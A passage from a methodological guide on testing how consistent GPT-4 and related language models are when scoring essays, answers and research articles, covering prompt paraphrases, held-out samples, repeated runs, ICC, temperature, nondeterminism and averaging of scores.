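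Suppose the test uses 100 essays. The score differences between the two runs of the original prompt average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Scores from the paraphrase average 0.3 points higher than scores from the original, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of that average is 0.8/√100, or 0.08, so the new wording clearly raises scores. It also changes the scores of individual essays relative to each other. If run-to-run variation is the same under both wordings, the part due to wording has a standard deviation of √(0.8² − 0.5²), or about 0.62 points. A constant shift is easy to correct, but correcting the relative changes would require knowing how the wording affected each essay.

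If human scores are available, the user should also compare how closely GPT-4 agrees with them under each wording. GPT-4 can reach the same QWK with two prompts but score many essays differently, because its errors can fall on different essays.

Sunkavalli used paraphrases to check whether the order of 11 models from harshest to mildest depended on the wording. The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order under both wordings minus the share in reverse order. For Brazilian exam essays with a Portuguese rubric, tau was 0.89, above the audit's preset threshold of 0.80. For American school essays with an English rubric, it was only 0.56. Of the 55 pairs, about 3 switched order in Portuguese and about 12 in English.

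This doesn't show that English prompts are less stable than Portuguese ones, because the essays and rubrics also differed. Near-ties may explain part of the result, since on one set of English essays the average scores of nine of the 11 models fell within 7% of the scale, and small shifts could easily reorder them. The gap between the harshest and mildest models remained large, at 33% of the scale with the original rubric and 26% with the paraphrase. The audit therefore gives good evidence that models differ in severity under either wording, but its ranking of the models on English essays applies only to the prompt that produced it.

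### Keeping texts back for the final check

Rewriting a prompt after testing it on a set of texts can inflate its agreement on those texts, just as choosing the best of several prompts does. Suppose GPT-4 gives 30 of 50 essays the same score as the teacher. The user reads the other 20, adds instructions that correct the scores of six, and sees exact agreement rise from 60% to 72%. The gain will carry over to other essays if the new instructions capture how the teacher marks, but not if they only fit those six essays. The user can't tell which is true from agreement on the same 50 essays.

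The Passau study has a mild form of this problem. The team improved the prompt using test answers that included prompt injections (instructions written into an answer to take control of the model), then used the same set of answers to produce the study's results. These results concern consistency rather than agreement with people, but they may still be better than they would be on new answers.

The remedy is to divide the human-scored texts into three groups before writing the first prompt. The first group supplies the examples, the second is for comparing and revising prompts, and the third, the held-out sample, is for measuring agreement once the prompt, model and settings are final. Yancey and colleagues kept their 180 potential examples out of the essays they used to measure agreement, and the British study of psychology assignments also held back texts for its final test. If the result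 on the held-out sample leads to another revision, the revised prompt has to be tested on new texts.

Cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses a prompt on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, can make better use of a small sample when a program chooses from a fixed list of prompts. It doesn't help if the person who wrote the prompts had already read all the texts and their scores.

The user can also test one or two paraphrases of the prompt on the held-out sample. If the final prompt reaches a QWK of 0.70 but equally clear paraphrases reach only 0.60, the user should report both figures and check agreement again after even a minor edit.

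## Measuring how much ratings change between identical runs

GPT-4 can give the same text a different score even when the prompt, settings and model stay the same. In some published studies, repeated scores hardly changed, while in others they varied about as much as the scores of different texts did. The studies disagree partly because they used different texts and reported different statistics, so users have to test GPT-4 on suitable texts to find out how stable its ratings will be.

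### A procedure for the test

The texts should resemble the ones GPT-4 will rate, with about the same mix of good, bad and middling work. A teacher could use last year's essays on the same assignment. For each text, the user sends an identical request several times, each in a new session. Asking again in the same conversation is not a true repeat, because the conversation includes the earlier score. Putting several copies of a text into one request doesn't work either; the Passau team tried this and got uniform results. Spreading the runs over different hours and days captures more of the variation a real user would see, but the user should then fix the model snapshot so that a change of model isn't mistaken for noise.

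Researchers should record every reply in full, with its date, model snapshot and settings. They should include replies without a valid score, because leaving them out makes the model look more consistent than it is. The full text can also show why a score changed. For example, Rony and Tan (2025), in *Educational justice*, noticed that GPT-4o sometimes changed the marking scheme between runs. It marked "Referencing and Citation" out of 10 in one run and "Use of Sources and Referencing" out of 15 in another.

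For a fixed number of requests, more texts are usually better than more runs per text. With 50 texts and three runs each, the estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation has a standard error of about 7% of its value, if the texts are about equally noisy. Running 15 texts 50 times each would measure the noise on those 15 very precisely but provide little information about other texts.

### Three ways to report the result

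Suppose GPT-4 scores five essays three times each on a six-point scale.

| Essay | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Matching pairs of runs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

The exact-match rate is the share of pairs of runs that gave the same score, here 9 of 15, or 60%. It is easy to understand, but rates from scales of different lengths are not comparable.

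The within-text standard deviation is the square root of the average variance, √0.20, or 0.45 points. It measures how far a text's scores typically fall from their average, in the units of the scale. Rony and Tan multiply a within-text standard deviation by 2.77 (1.96 times √2) to get the repeatability coefficient. If the noise is roughly normal, two runs on the same text will differ by less than this coefficient in 95% of cases. In the example, the coefficient is 1.24 points, so a difference of two points between runs would be unusual.

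The single-run ICC indicates how well scores from one run distinguish these particular essays, by comparing the differences between the essays with the noise. The variance of the five average scores is 0.91, but 0.07 of this is noise that remains after averaging three runs (0.20 divided by three). That leaves 0.84 for differences between the essays, so the ICC is 0.84/(0.84 + 0.20), or 0.81.

A report should give all three figures and the scores for each text. In the example, GPT-4 gave the same score on every run for two essays but not for three others, and the summary figures don't show this difference.

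### What an ICC of 0.999 meant

In the Passau study, *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, GPT-4 rated 108 answers ten times between April and June 2023 and once more in July. The ICC among the ten ratings was 0.999 for both content and style. The ICC between the average of those ten ratings and the July rating was 0.944.

Both figures are ICCs for averages. The 0.999 describes the average of ten ratings, but a student who submits an answer normally gets one. The Spearman-Brown formula also works in reverse. If the average of k ratings has reliability R, a single rating has

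r = R / (k − (k − 1)R).

The formula gives 0.99 for R = 0.999 and k = 10, and 0.89 for R = 0.944 and k = 2. The second result is approximate because the formula assumes that the two ratings are equally reliable, but one of them was an average of ten.

A single-run ICC of 0.99 is still very high. GPT-4 gave the same score every time on most answers, but its ratings of at least one answer's content had a standard deviation of 1.21 stars. Eleven ratings vary that much if, for instance, ten are identical and one is four stars away. Such a case barely affects an ICC calculated over 108 answers, even though the student would notice the difference.

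Run-to-run noise alone cannot explain the July result. If the ten earlier ratings show how noisy GPT-4 was, their average should have agreed with another rating from the same model at above 0.99. Something else had probably changed by July, perhaps the model itself. The size of the change is uncertain, partly because the study reports the same ICC, confidence interval and F value for content and for style. Different scores would almost never produce identical statistics, so one set of statistics was probably copied by mistake.

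The wide range of answers also made a high ICC easy to reach. Five of the 14 types of answer were not real attempts at the question. GPT-4 could score those the same way every time even if it couldn't tell a three-star answer from a four-star one. Including them probably also raised the correlation between content and style scores (0.87), because nonsense deserves a low score on both.

Another test in the study suggests that individual ratings were less robust than the ICC implies. It measured the effect of changing an answer's style, which repeating identical requests can't show. The team had each answer rewritten in the style of the rapper Warren G, keeping its meaning, and GPT-4 rated the new versions. Content scores differed by only 0.056 stars on average, and the team concluded that GPT-4 could separate content from style. But the differences had a standard deviation of 1.33 stars, so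 the content scores of many answers must have changed by a star or more, with rises and falls canceling out. In the study's example, an answer's content score fell from four stars to three.

### Replies that are hard to tell apart

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose texts of nearly equal quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 questions in ten categories, such as writing, coding and ethics. Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every reply 50 times on a ten-point scale at temperature 1. The two sets of replies averaged 9.3 and 9.4. Neither judge is the original GPT-4, so the study is evidence about smaller related models.

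In Yagubyan's data, the single-run ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. ICCs for the average of all 50 scores would have been 0.985 and 0.994. Comparing those with the Passau figure of 0.999 would have shown almost no difference between the studies.

Yagubyan estimates the within-text standard deviation at about 0.60 points, which gives a repeatability coefficient of 1.66. It would therefore be quite ordinary for a text to score 8 in one run and 9 in the next. The estimate may be a little high, because it comes from a calculation that attributes 44.7% of the variance to noise, whereas the ICCs imply 23% for one judge and 42% for the other. The calculation pools both judges, so it probably counts some consistent differences between them as noise.

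The judges also compared the two replies to each question 50 times. Yagubyan's flip rate, the share of trials that did not give the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. Two single runs disagree more often than that, although Yagubyan equates the rate with one evaluation in seven changing on a second run. For example, if a question has a flip rate of 20% and no ties, the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

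Flip rates also varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%. (The rate can exceed 50% because a tie was a third possible verdict.) Both judges were stable on knowledge and role-play questions. On coding questions, GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 39% and GPT-4.1-mini 22%, while on reasoning questions the rates were 11% and 32%. These figures are rough because each category had about three questions, but they don't suggest that topics on which one judge is stable will be stable for another.

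Yagubyan shuffled the order of the replies between trials, so the requests were not quite identical, and some of the flips may be due to the order. Repeating the request several times with each order unchanged would isolate run-to-run noise.

### How both results can be right

The ICC depends on the texts as well as on the rater. For repeated runs it is

ICC = (variance between texts) / (variance between texts + run variance).

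Suppose the run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which is realistic for GPT-4 on a five-point scale. The two runs that Ruder and colleagues compared on descriptions of emotions differed by a root mean squared error of 0.61, which corresponds to noise of about 0.43 in each run. If the standard deviation between texts is 1.5 points, the ICC is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.16), or 0.93. If it is only 0.4 points, the ICC is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16), or 0.50, even though the rater is equally noisy in both cases.

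The same reasoning applies to Yagubyan's results. With noise of 0.60 points, texts that differed by two points on the ten-point scale would have given an ICC of 0.92. This assumes the same noise on weaker texts, but the noise could be greater in the middle of the scale, because scores near 9.4 have little room to move upward.

The two studies differ in model and temperature as well as in how varied their texts were. The Passau team set the temperature to 0, which reduces variability, and neither study shows how much each factor contributed to the difference in ICC. Still, the ICC of 0.99 is little help in predicting how GPT-4 would separate 30 competent essays, or the 0.58 in predicting how a judge would sort good answers from nonsense. A user's own texts will usually be more varied than one set and less varied than the other, and the ICC is informative only if the test texts are about as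 varied as the real ones.

### GPT-4 on essays, reviews and example sentences

Rony and Tan had each model mark 26 real student essays from a business diploma course five times each. GPT-4's single-run ICC was about 0.5, far below the Passau figure, and GPT-4o's was about 0.75. GPT-4's repeatability coefficient was 12.61 marks. If the researchers calculated it in the usual way, GPT-4's marks for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 4.6, and an ICC of 0.5 means that the essays' underlying marks varied by about the same amount. GPT-4's ICC was therefore low both because its marks changed between runs and because it gave the essays a narrow range of marks.

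In the same study, GPT-4's agreement with the human marker was close to zero. Noise alone cannot explain this, because ratings with a reliability of 0.5 can still have a correlation of up to 0.71 with the marker's. GPT-4 must also have differed from the marker in ways that persisted from run to run.

Results for product reviews were mixed. In *Scaling Technology Acceptance Analysis with Large Language Model (LLM) Annotation Systems* (Smolinski, Januszewicz and Winiarski, 2024), GPT-4 rated 15 Amazon reviews of refurbished iPhones 50 times. It judged what each review implied about the phone's usefulness, its ease of use, the influence of other people, and the support available to users. The scale ran from 1 (clearly negative) to 5 (clearly positive), with 0 for reviews that gave no information.

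Smolinski and colleagues did not use the ICC, because 0 was a category rather than a point on the scale and some sets of ratings hardly varied. They measured agreement between pairs of runs with a statistic that penalizes larger differences more heavily, and reported averages from 0.72 to 0.86. These averages are doubtful. For ratings of the influence of other people, they reported 0.86, but GPT-4 gave its most common answer in at least 48 of the 50 runs for every review, which implies agreement of at least 0.98.

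When GPT-4 rated the same review repeatedly, it was very consistent about the influence of other people, mainly because it kept answering that the reviews contained no information on it. Its ratings of ease of use varied much more. On four of the 15 reviews, the most common score appeared in fewer than half of the runs, and on one of those four it appeared only 17 times.

Smolinski and colleagues also publish the scores from one complete run, which show what a user who ran GPT-4 only once would have received. Excluding scores for the influence of other people, 13 of the 45 scores differ from the most common score over 50 runs. Most differ by one point, but one review got a 2 for ease of use although its most common score was 4.

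Results for different criteria are also hard to compare if the texts vary more on some criteria than on others. In *Automatically Suggesting Diverse Example Sentences for L2 Japanese Learners*, GPT-4 Turbo rated the same material three times. Unlike the Passau study, the paper reports single-rating ICCs, both for the three runs and for three human raters.

| Rating | GPT-4 Turbo, three runs | Three people |
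|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the sentence | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Whether to reject the sentence | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Variety of sentence structure | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Ranking of the systems that supplied the sentences | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Whether the word has the same meaning as in the original context | 0.64 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo was not necessarily much more consistent about difficulty than about word meaning, because the sentences varied a lot in difficulty and very little in word meaning. The researchers had deliberately requested sentences at beginner, intermediate and advanced levels. Raters marked only about 2% of the sentences from one system, and 13% of those from the two others, as using the word in a different sense.

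By a rough calculation, the criterion with the lowest ICC could have a higher exact-match rate than difficulty. If GPT-4 Turbo chose "different" for 9% of the sentences, an ICC of 0.64 would mean that two runs agreed on about 94% of them. If it used the five difficulty levels equally often and its ratings never differed by more than one level between runs, an ICC of 0.94 would mean that two runs agreed on only about 76%.

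The columns in the table also measure different things, since the first compares one model with itself and the second compares different people with each other. To learn whether GPT-4 is more consistent than a person, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the same sentences again after a break. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the usual collections of human ratings don't include these repeat ratings.

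They did repeat the test for three open-weight models, none of them a version of GPT-4. Each model judged the same material three times, and Krippendorff's alpha measured how well the runs agreed. When the models decided whether summaries were faithful to their articles, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose between chatbot conversations, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Models from companies other than OpenAI can therefore be inconsistent too, but consistency varies so much between models that a figure for one is a poor guide to another.

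Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found that alpha barely changed. This is expected, because alpha estimates how well single runs agree, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise. An ICC for averages, by contrast, rises towards 1 as the researcher adds runs, even though the model is no more consistent.

### When single scores and paired verdicts conflict

A user can also check whether GPT-4's ratings are consistent across methods. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had several models score chatbot replies on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs. GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its comparisons in 27.95% of pairs. The rate was 23.32% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 36.65% for a Llama model with 3 billion.

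Not all of these conflicts are contradictions. Wang and colleagues count a conflict when GPT-4o scores two replies 4 each but prefers one when it sees both, even though a five-point scale is too coarse to record every small preference. They also count pairs with different scores and a tied verdict. The serious conflicts are those where the lower-scored reply wins, and the overall rate doesn't show how common they were.

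In Yagubyan's study, the average scores for competing replies differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet on many questions the judges kept choosing the same winner. Yagubyan infers that forced choices exaggerate differences. That may be true, but a steady preference could also reflect a real difference too small for the scores to capture. Only an outside standard, such as human preferences, could show which explanation is right.

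Wang and colleagues also looked for inconsistencies among verdicts. One kind is circular, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The other involves ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. GPT-4o produced at least one such inconsistency in 11.70% of sets of four replies and 24.33% of sets of five.

A set of five replies contains ten possible trios and a set of four contains only four, so the larger set has more opportunities for a violation. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o was less consistent on larger sets. If violations occurred independently, both figures would correspond to about 3% of trios. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the violations to ties. Such violations are not necessarily irrational, because a judge that cannot detect a small difference between A and B, or between B and C, may still detect the larger difference between A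 and C.

Scores and verdicts can both vary between identical runs, and the conflict rate does not distinguish this noise from lasting disagreement between the two methods. A user who finds many conflicts should repeat both kinds of request before trying to explain them. Noise is the likely cause if a pair's conflicts appear in some runs but not others, but if GPT-4 consistently scores A higher and chooses B, the two methods are probably measuring different things.

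### Separating texts, raters and runs

The single-run ICC divides the variance of scores into two parts, one for the texts and one for everything that changes between runs. Generalizability theory extends this to several sources of error. The researcher estimates how much variance each source contributes and uses the estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with a different number of raters, tasks or runs.

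Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied this theory to the writing section of the AP Chinese exam, an American test that can earn students college credit. Thirty learners each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven AI models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The table shows the parts of the variance that affect how students rank on the stories.

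| Source of variance | Two people | Seven AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between students | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| Students who do better on one story than on the other | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| Raters who favor particular students on both stories | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Everything else, including run-to-run noise | 0.068 | 0.311 |

If one rater scores one story per student, the reliability of the ranking is the first row divided by the sum of all four. This is 0.286/0.506, or 0.57, for the people and 0.345/0.880, or 0.39, for the models. With two raters and two stories, the last row is divided by four and the two rows above it by two, which raises the reliability to 0.75 for the people and 0.65 for the models. The models' reliability was lower on the emails, at 0.29 for one rater and one email.

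Reliability also depends on what the scores are for. A teacher who cares only about the quality of this particular story should count the second row as real differences between texts, not error. Reliability then rises to 0.75 for one person and 0.54 for one model. Studies that repeat GPT-4's rating of a single essay per student measure reliability only in this narrower sense. They cannot show whether the student would have done as well on another task.

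Most of the gap between people and models comes from the last row, but its source is unclear because Song and colleagues treated seven different models as the raters and report no repeated runs. The 0.311 may be mostly noise that would change on a second run, or mostly stable disagreements between models about particular stories. The seven models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1, a reasoning model, and included models from Google and Anthropic, so the estimates describe a model picked at random from this group, not GPT-4. All the figures are rough because the study had 30 students and only two human raters.

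Yagubyan's study suggests that stable disagreements between models can be substantial. The majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini matched on only 22 of 29 questions, even after 50 comparisons per question, which should remove most of the noise.

To separate lasting disagreements between models from run-to-run noise, a researcher needs at least two models (or two wordings of the prompt) and several runs of each on every text. Suppose the variance is 1.00 for the texts, 0.30 for the lasting disagreements, and 0.20 for the noise. One score from one model then has a reliability of 1/1.50, or 0.67, and averaging more runs of that model can't raise it above 1/1.30, or 0.77.

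## Setting the temperature and the number of runs

If GPT-4's ratings vary between identical runs, a user can set the temperature to 0 or average several scores for each text. Temperature 0 removes most of the variation, but it hides how close the model came to giving a different score. Averaging keeps that information, and in most studies of research papers it brought the model's ranking closer to the human one. Neither method corrects scores that are too high or too low on every run.

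### Why identical requests return different scores

At temperatures above 0, scores vary mainly because the software draws each token at random. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so any remaining variation has to come from the calculation of the probabilities. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. When the company added the same eight numbers in many different orders, it got 102 different totals.

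A small example shows how this can change a rating. Before the model computes probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for every token, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely. Suppose the logit for "4" is the sum of eight numbers, 10.0 followed by 0.04 seven times, and the computer keeps three significant digits. The logit for "3" is 10.1 regardless of the order of addition.

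| Order of addition | Logit for "4" | Logit for "3" | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number after another: each 0.04 disappears, because 10.04 rounds to 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 3 |
| Two groups of four: 10.0 and 0.16, which add up to 10.16 and round to 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 4 |

The exact total is 10.28, so the score should be 4. Rounding errors in a real model are usually much smaller than in this example, so they change the score only when two scores are nearly tied. If the probability of a 4 is 0.95, rounding will almost never change the score.

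The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests from many users in batches. When the batch is large, each core of the processor can do a whole sum alone. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits a sum between several cores and then adds up the parts. In the example, the essay would get a 3 when the server is busy and a 4 when it is quiet. The user cannot see the other requests, so the change looks random.

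Thinking Machines Lab showed that the older explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, does not give the main cause, since a processor that repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. The company then rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. Before the change, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies, and afterwards they produced only one, according to a post on OpenAI's user forum that is also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, accepted the batch explanation and built a repeatable mode on it.

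At temperature 0, a prompt that asks only for a score should give more stable ratings than one that asks for comments first. Rounding can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and comments add more tokens where this can happen. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text and may give a different score, even if no two scores were nearly tied at the start.

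### What is known about GPT-4 at temperature 0

GPT-4's replies varied even at temperature 0. In December 2023, Schmidt, Hair and colleagues had GPT-4 extract facts from the abstracts of 30 research studies, then repeated the requests (*Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, 2024). All the numbers and yes-or-no answers stayed the same. Of the answers in words, only 69% were identical, and 7% differed substantially.

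Consistency in extracting the number of participants from abstracts is weak evidence that scores are stable. An abstract usually states that number, so the model is unlikely to assign nearly equal probabilities to two different answers. Near-equal probabilities are much more likely when an essay is on the border between a 3 and a 4.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and four other models, but not the original GPT-4. They ran each model ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions at temperature 0. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of the logical deduction questions, but to only 50% of the college mathematics questions. Its wording varied between runs on every mathematics question.

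The 50% figure counts only cases where all ten runs agreed, which would happen about half the time even if each run had a 93% chance of giving the usual answer. The abstract's gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible accuracy comes from picking the best or the worst of the ten answers separately for every question. The accuracy of actual runs differed by up to 15 percentage points. Models' answers were also less consistent across runs when their replies were longer. This may be because every token is another chance to diverge, but harder questions may also need longer replies.

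The cause of GPT-4's variation is still uncertain because outside researchers could not inspect OpenAI's servers, and Atil and colleagues write that they can only speculate about it. However, they found that a small Llama model gave repeatable results on their own processors without the usual methods of speeding up replies. This suggests that the variation depends more on how a company runs a model than on the model itself.

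*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) lists another hypothesis, that the model used a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized subnetworks. If requests in the same batch compete for space in a subnetwork, other users' texts could affect the path a token takes. This remains untested because OpenAI never published GPT-4's design. Changes in batch size are a likely explanation for GPT-4's variation because they affect the output of ordinary software for running language models, but nobody has shown that they caused it.

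OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023 that makes the random draws come out the same way each time, but answers could still vary. OpenAI said it would try to make output repeatable but did not guarantee it, and it returned a code that let users notice changes to its system. At temperature 0, there are no random draws for a seed to fix. GPT-4o's answers still varied when Atil and colleagues used a fixed seed.

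Some newer models do not let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested the effect of temperature on GPT-5.4 because it was the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic that let users change the temperature with all other settings at their defaults. With a model like GPT-5, a user who wants steadier scores can only change the prompt or average more runs.

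### Three ways to get a score

One run at temperature 0 normally returns the most likely score. The mean of several runs at a higher temperature also reflects how often the model gives other scores. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) illustrates the difference with four hypothetical research articles, scored from 1 to 4.

| Article | Human score | Five model scores | Most common score | Mean |
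|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 2.6 |

A run at temperature 0 would probably give every article a 3. The means put the articles in the right order, although only the mean for B matches the human score. Averaging is therefore more useful for ranking texts than for scoring them accurately.

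Instead of estimating the probabilities from repeated runs, a user can request them directly, if the service provides them. Liu and colleagues proposed this in *G-Eval*, their study of news summaries. They multiplied each possible score by its probability and added up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the probabilities for one essay are 0.25 for a 3, 0.60 for a 4 and 0.15 for a 5. The weighted score is 0.75 + 2.40 + 0.75 = 3.90. For another essay they are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, so the weighted score is 1.20 + 2.20 + 0.25 = 3.65. At temperature 0, both essays would get a 4.

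The mean of many runs at temperature 1 would approach the same values, but slowly. With five runs, the mean for either essay would typically be off by almost 0.3 points, more than the difference between the essays. Liu and colleagues had to estimate the weighted score from repeated runs, with 20 scores per summary, because OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities at the time.

Weighting scores by their probabilities works best when the prompt asks only for the score, because comments concentrate the probabilities on fewer scores. Repeated runs don't have this problem, because each run can produce different comments.

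A temperature of 1 is a sensible choice for repeated runs because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures move the mean towards the most likely score, while higher ones add noise without improving the judgments. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), higher temperatures slightly worsened models' ratings of innovation and made some models less consistent. In one of the paper's two demonstrations, for example, Mistral Large's consistency rate fell from 0.911 at temperature 0 to 0.611 at temperature 1.5.

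### Research papers scored up to 30 times

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and his colleagues ran the most extensive tests of averaging. They had models rate journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, a national assessment that helps determine research funding. Experts had rated each article from 1* (nationally recognized) to 4* (world-leading) for originality, significance and rigor. The models received nearly the same instructions as the experts, but only the title and abstract of each article.

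The REF destroyed the scores of individual articles and published only summaries for each department, so Thelwall used the department's average as a proxy for each article's score. If 90% of a department's articles got 4* and 10% got 3*, the proxy for each article is 3.9. Using the proxy lowers the correlations, because articles from the same department differ in quality. It still allows a fair comparison between scoring methods, unless one of them favors some departments for reasons other than quality, such as a polished style.

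Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, had GPT-4o-mini score each article 30 times, using up to 200 articles from each of 34 fields. In most fields, the correlation between the model's average score and the proxy rose as they averaged more runs. With all 30 runs, the correlation ranged from −0.12 in clinical medicine to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience.

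These correlations are higher than a user should expect on ordinary articles, because Thelwall and Yaghi sampled from the departments with the highest and lowest averages. In a much larger dataset without this selection, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the proxy averaged 0.25. In several fields of the smaller study, the correlation was close to the highest that even perfect scores could have achieved. Thelwall and Yaghi find this implausible and suggest that the best departments may write better abstracts.

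In a few humanities fields, the correlation fell as the number of runs increased. The researchers repeated the calculation in another programming language to rule out a mistake and got the same result. Averaging several runs separates articles that a single run would score the same, and in these fields the extra distinctions apparently contradicted the departments' ranking.

Thelwall also had direct human scores for a smaller set of 51 articles. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) reports that individual ChatGPT scores correlated with these human scores at 0.38, and averages of 30 ChatGPT scores at 0.67. The gain from averaging is large, though both figures are rough because there were so few articles.

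### Weighting by probability, and asking for percentages

In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) compared ways of obtaining GPT-4o-mini's score probabilities for 96,800 REF articles. They ran each method five times per article. The standard prompt let the model write a report along with its score. A shorter prompt asked only for the score, and the researchers weighted the possible scores by their token probabilities.

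OpenAI's service returned at most five alternatives for each token, and some of these were not scores. In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities are 0.3 for a 4, 0.1 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 2, and the rest belongs to other tokens. Dividing each by their total of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the weighted score is 3.4. The method can go wrong with fractional scores, because a score such as 2.5 takes up several tokens.

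The weighted scores correlated slightly more strongly with the proxy than scores from the standard prompt did. They gave the best results in 24 of the 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, but did less well in the arts and humanities. The improvement came from the probabilities, not the shorter prompt, because when the researchers used only the most likely score from the short prompt, the correlation was lower than with the standard prompt.

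Asking the model to state the probabilities itself worked much worse. Thelwall and Yang asked for the percentage chance that an article belonged to each of the four levels. For health and life science articles, more than half of the replies were identical: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*. All of these articles would get the same weighted score of 2.9. The percentages also didn't match the model's ordinary replies. When it gave 3* a 40% chance, it chose 3* in more than 90% of those replies.

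Token probabilities also change between identical requests. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o-mini gave the same short reply, a score of 3*, in four of five runs, but the probability of a 3* was 82% in two of them and 92% in the other two. Random sampling can't explain this difference, because the words before the score were the same. The odds of a 3* against a 4* more than doubled, which seems a lot for rounding error, so OpenAI may have run the requests on different hardware or software. The weighted score changed by only 0.1 points, from 3.18 to 3.08, but averaging a few weighted scores is still worthwhile for a user who needs fine distinctions.

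*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation*, a later comparison, shows how much a single weighted score can achieve. It used GPT-4.1-mini (called 4o-mini in one of the paper's tables) to score 2,780 health and life science articles with 58 similar prompts. The benchmark was scores by Thelwall himself, who is not an expert in these fields.

| Method | Correlation with one prompt, on average | Correlation when averaging all 58 prompts |
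|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 0.400 | 0.523 |
| Scores weighted by probability | 0.486 | 0.523 |

One weighted score gave about 70% of the improvement from averaging ordinary scores over 58 prompts, at a small fraction of the cost. Weighting also made the choice of prompt less important. The correlations for individual prompts ranged from 0.322 to 0.448 with ordinary scores and from 0.442 to 0.517 with weighted ones.

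Some users will want comments as well as accurate scores. Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025), in *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, combined five ordinary runs with five weighted ones to score articles by researchers in Mauritius. They expected ten weighted runs to be more accurate, but they needed the reports from the ordinary runs to interpret the scores. They had no expert scores to check this combination against.

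### How many runs are worth paying for

The benefit of averaging depends on how much the model's scores vary between runs, and a user can predict the benefit from the single-run ICC. Suppose each score is the sum of S, the average score the model would give the text over infinitely many runs, and E, the noise in that run. Suppose also that the noise is unrelated to the human scores and independent between runs.

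Averaging doesn't change the covariance between the model's scores and the human scores, because only S contributes to it. It does reduce the variance of the model's scores. If the variance of single scores is 1, then the variance of S is the ICC and the variance of E is 1 − ICC. The variance of the mean of k runs is

ICC + (1 − ICC)/k = (1 + (k − 1)ICC)/k.

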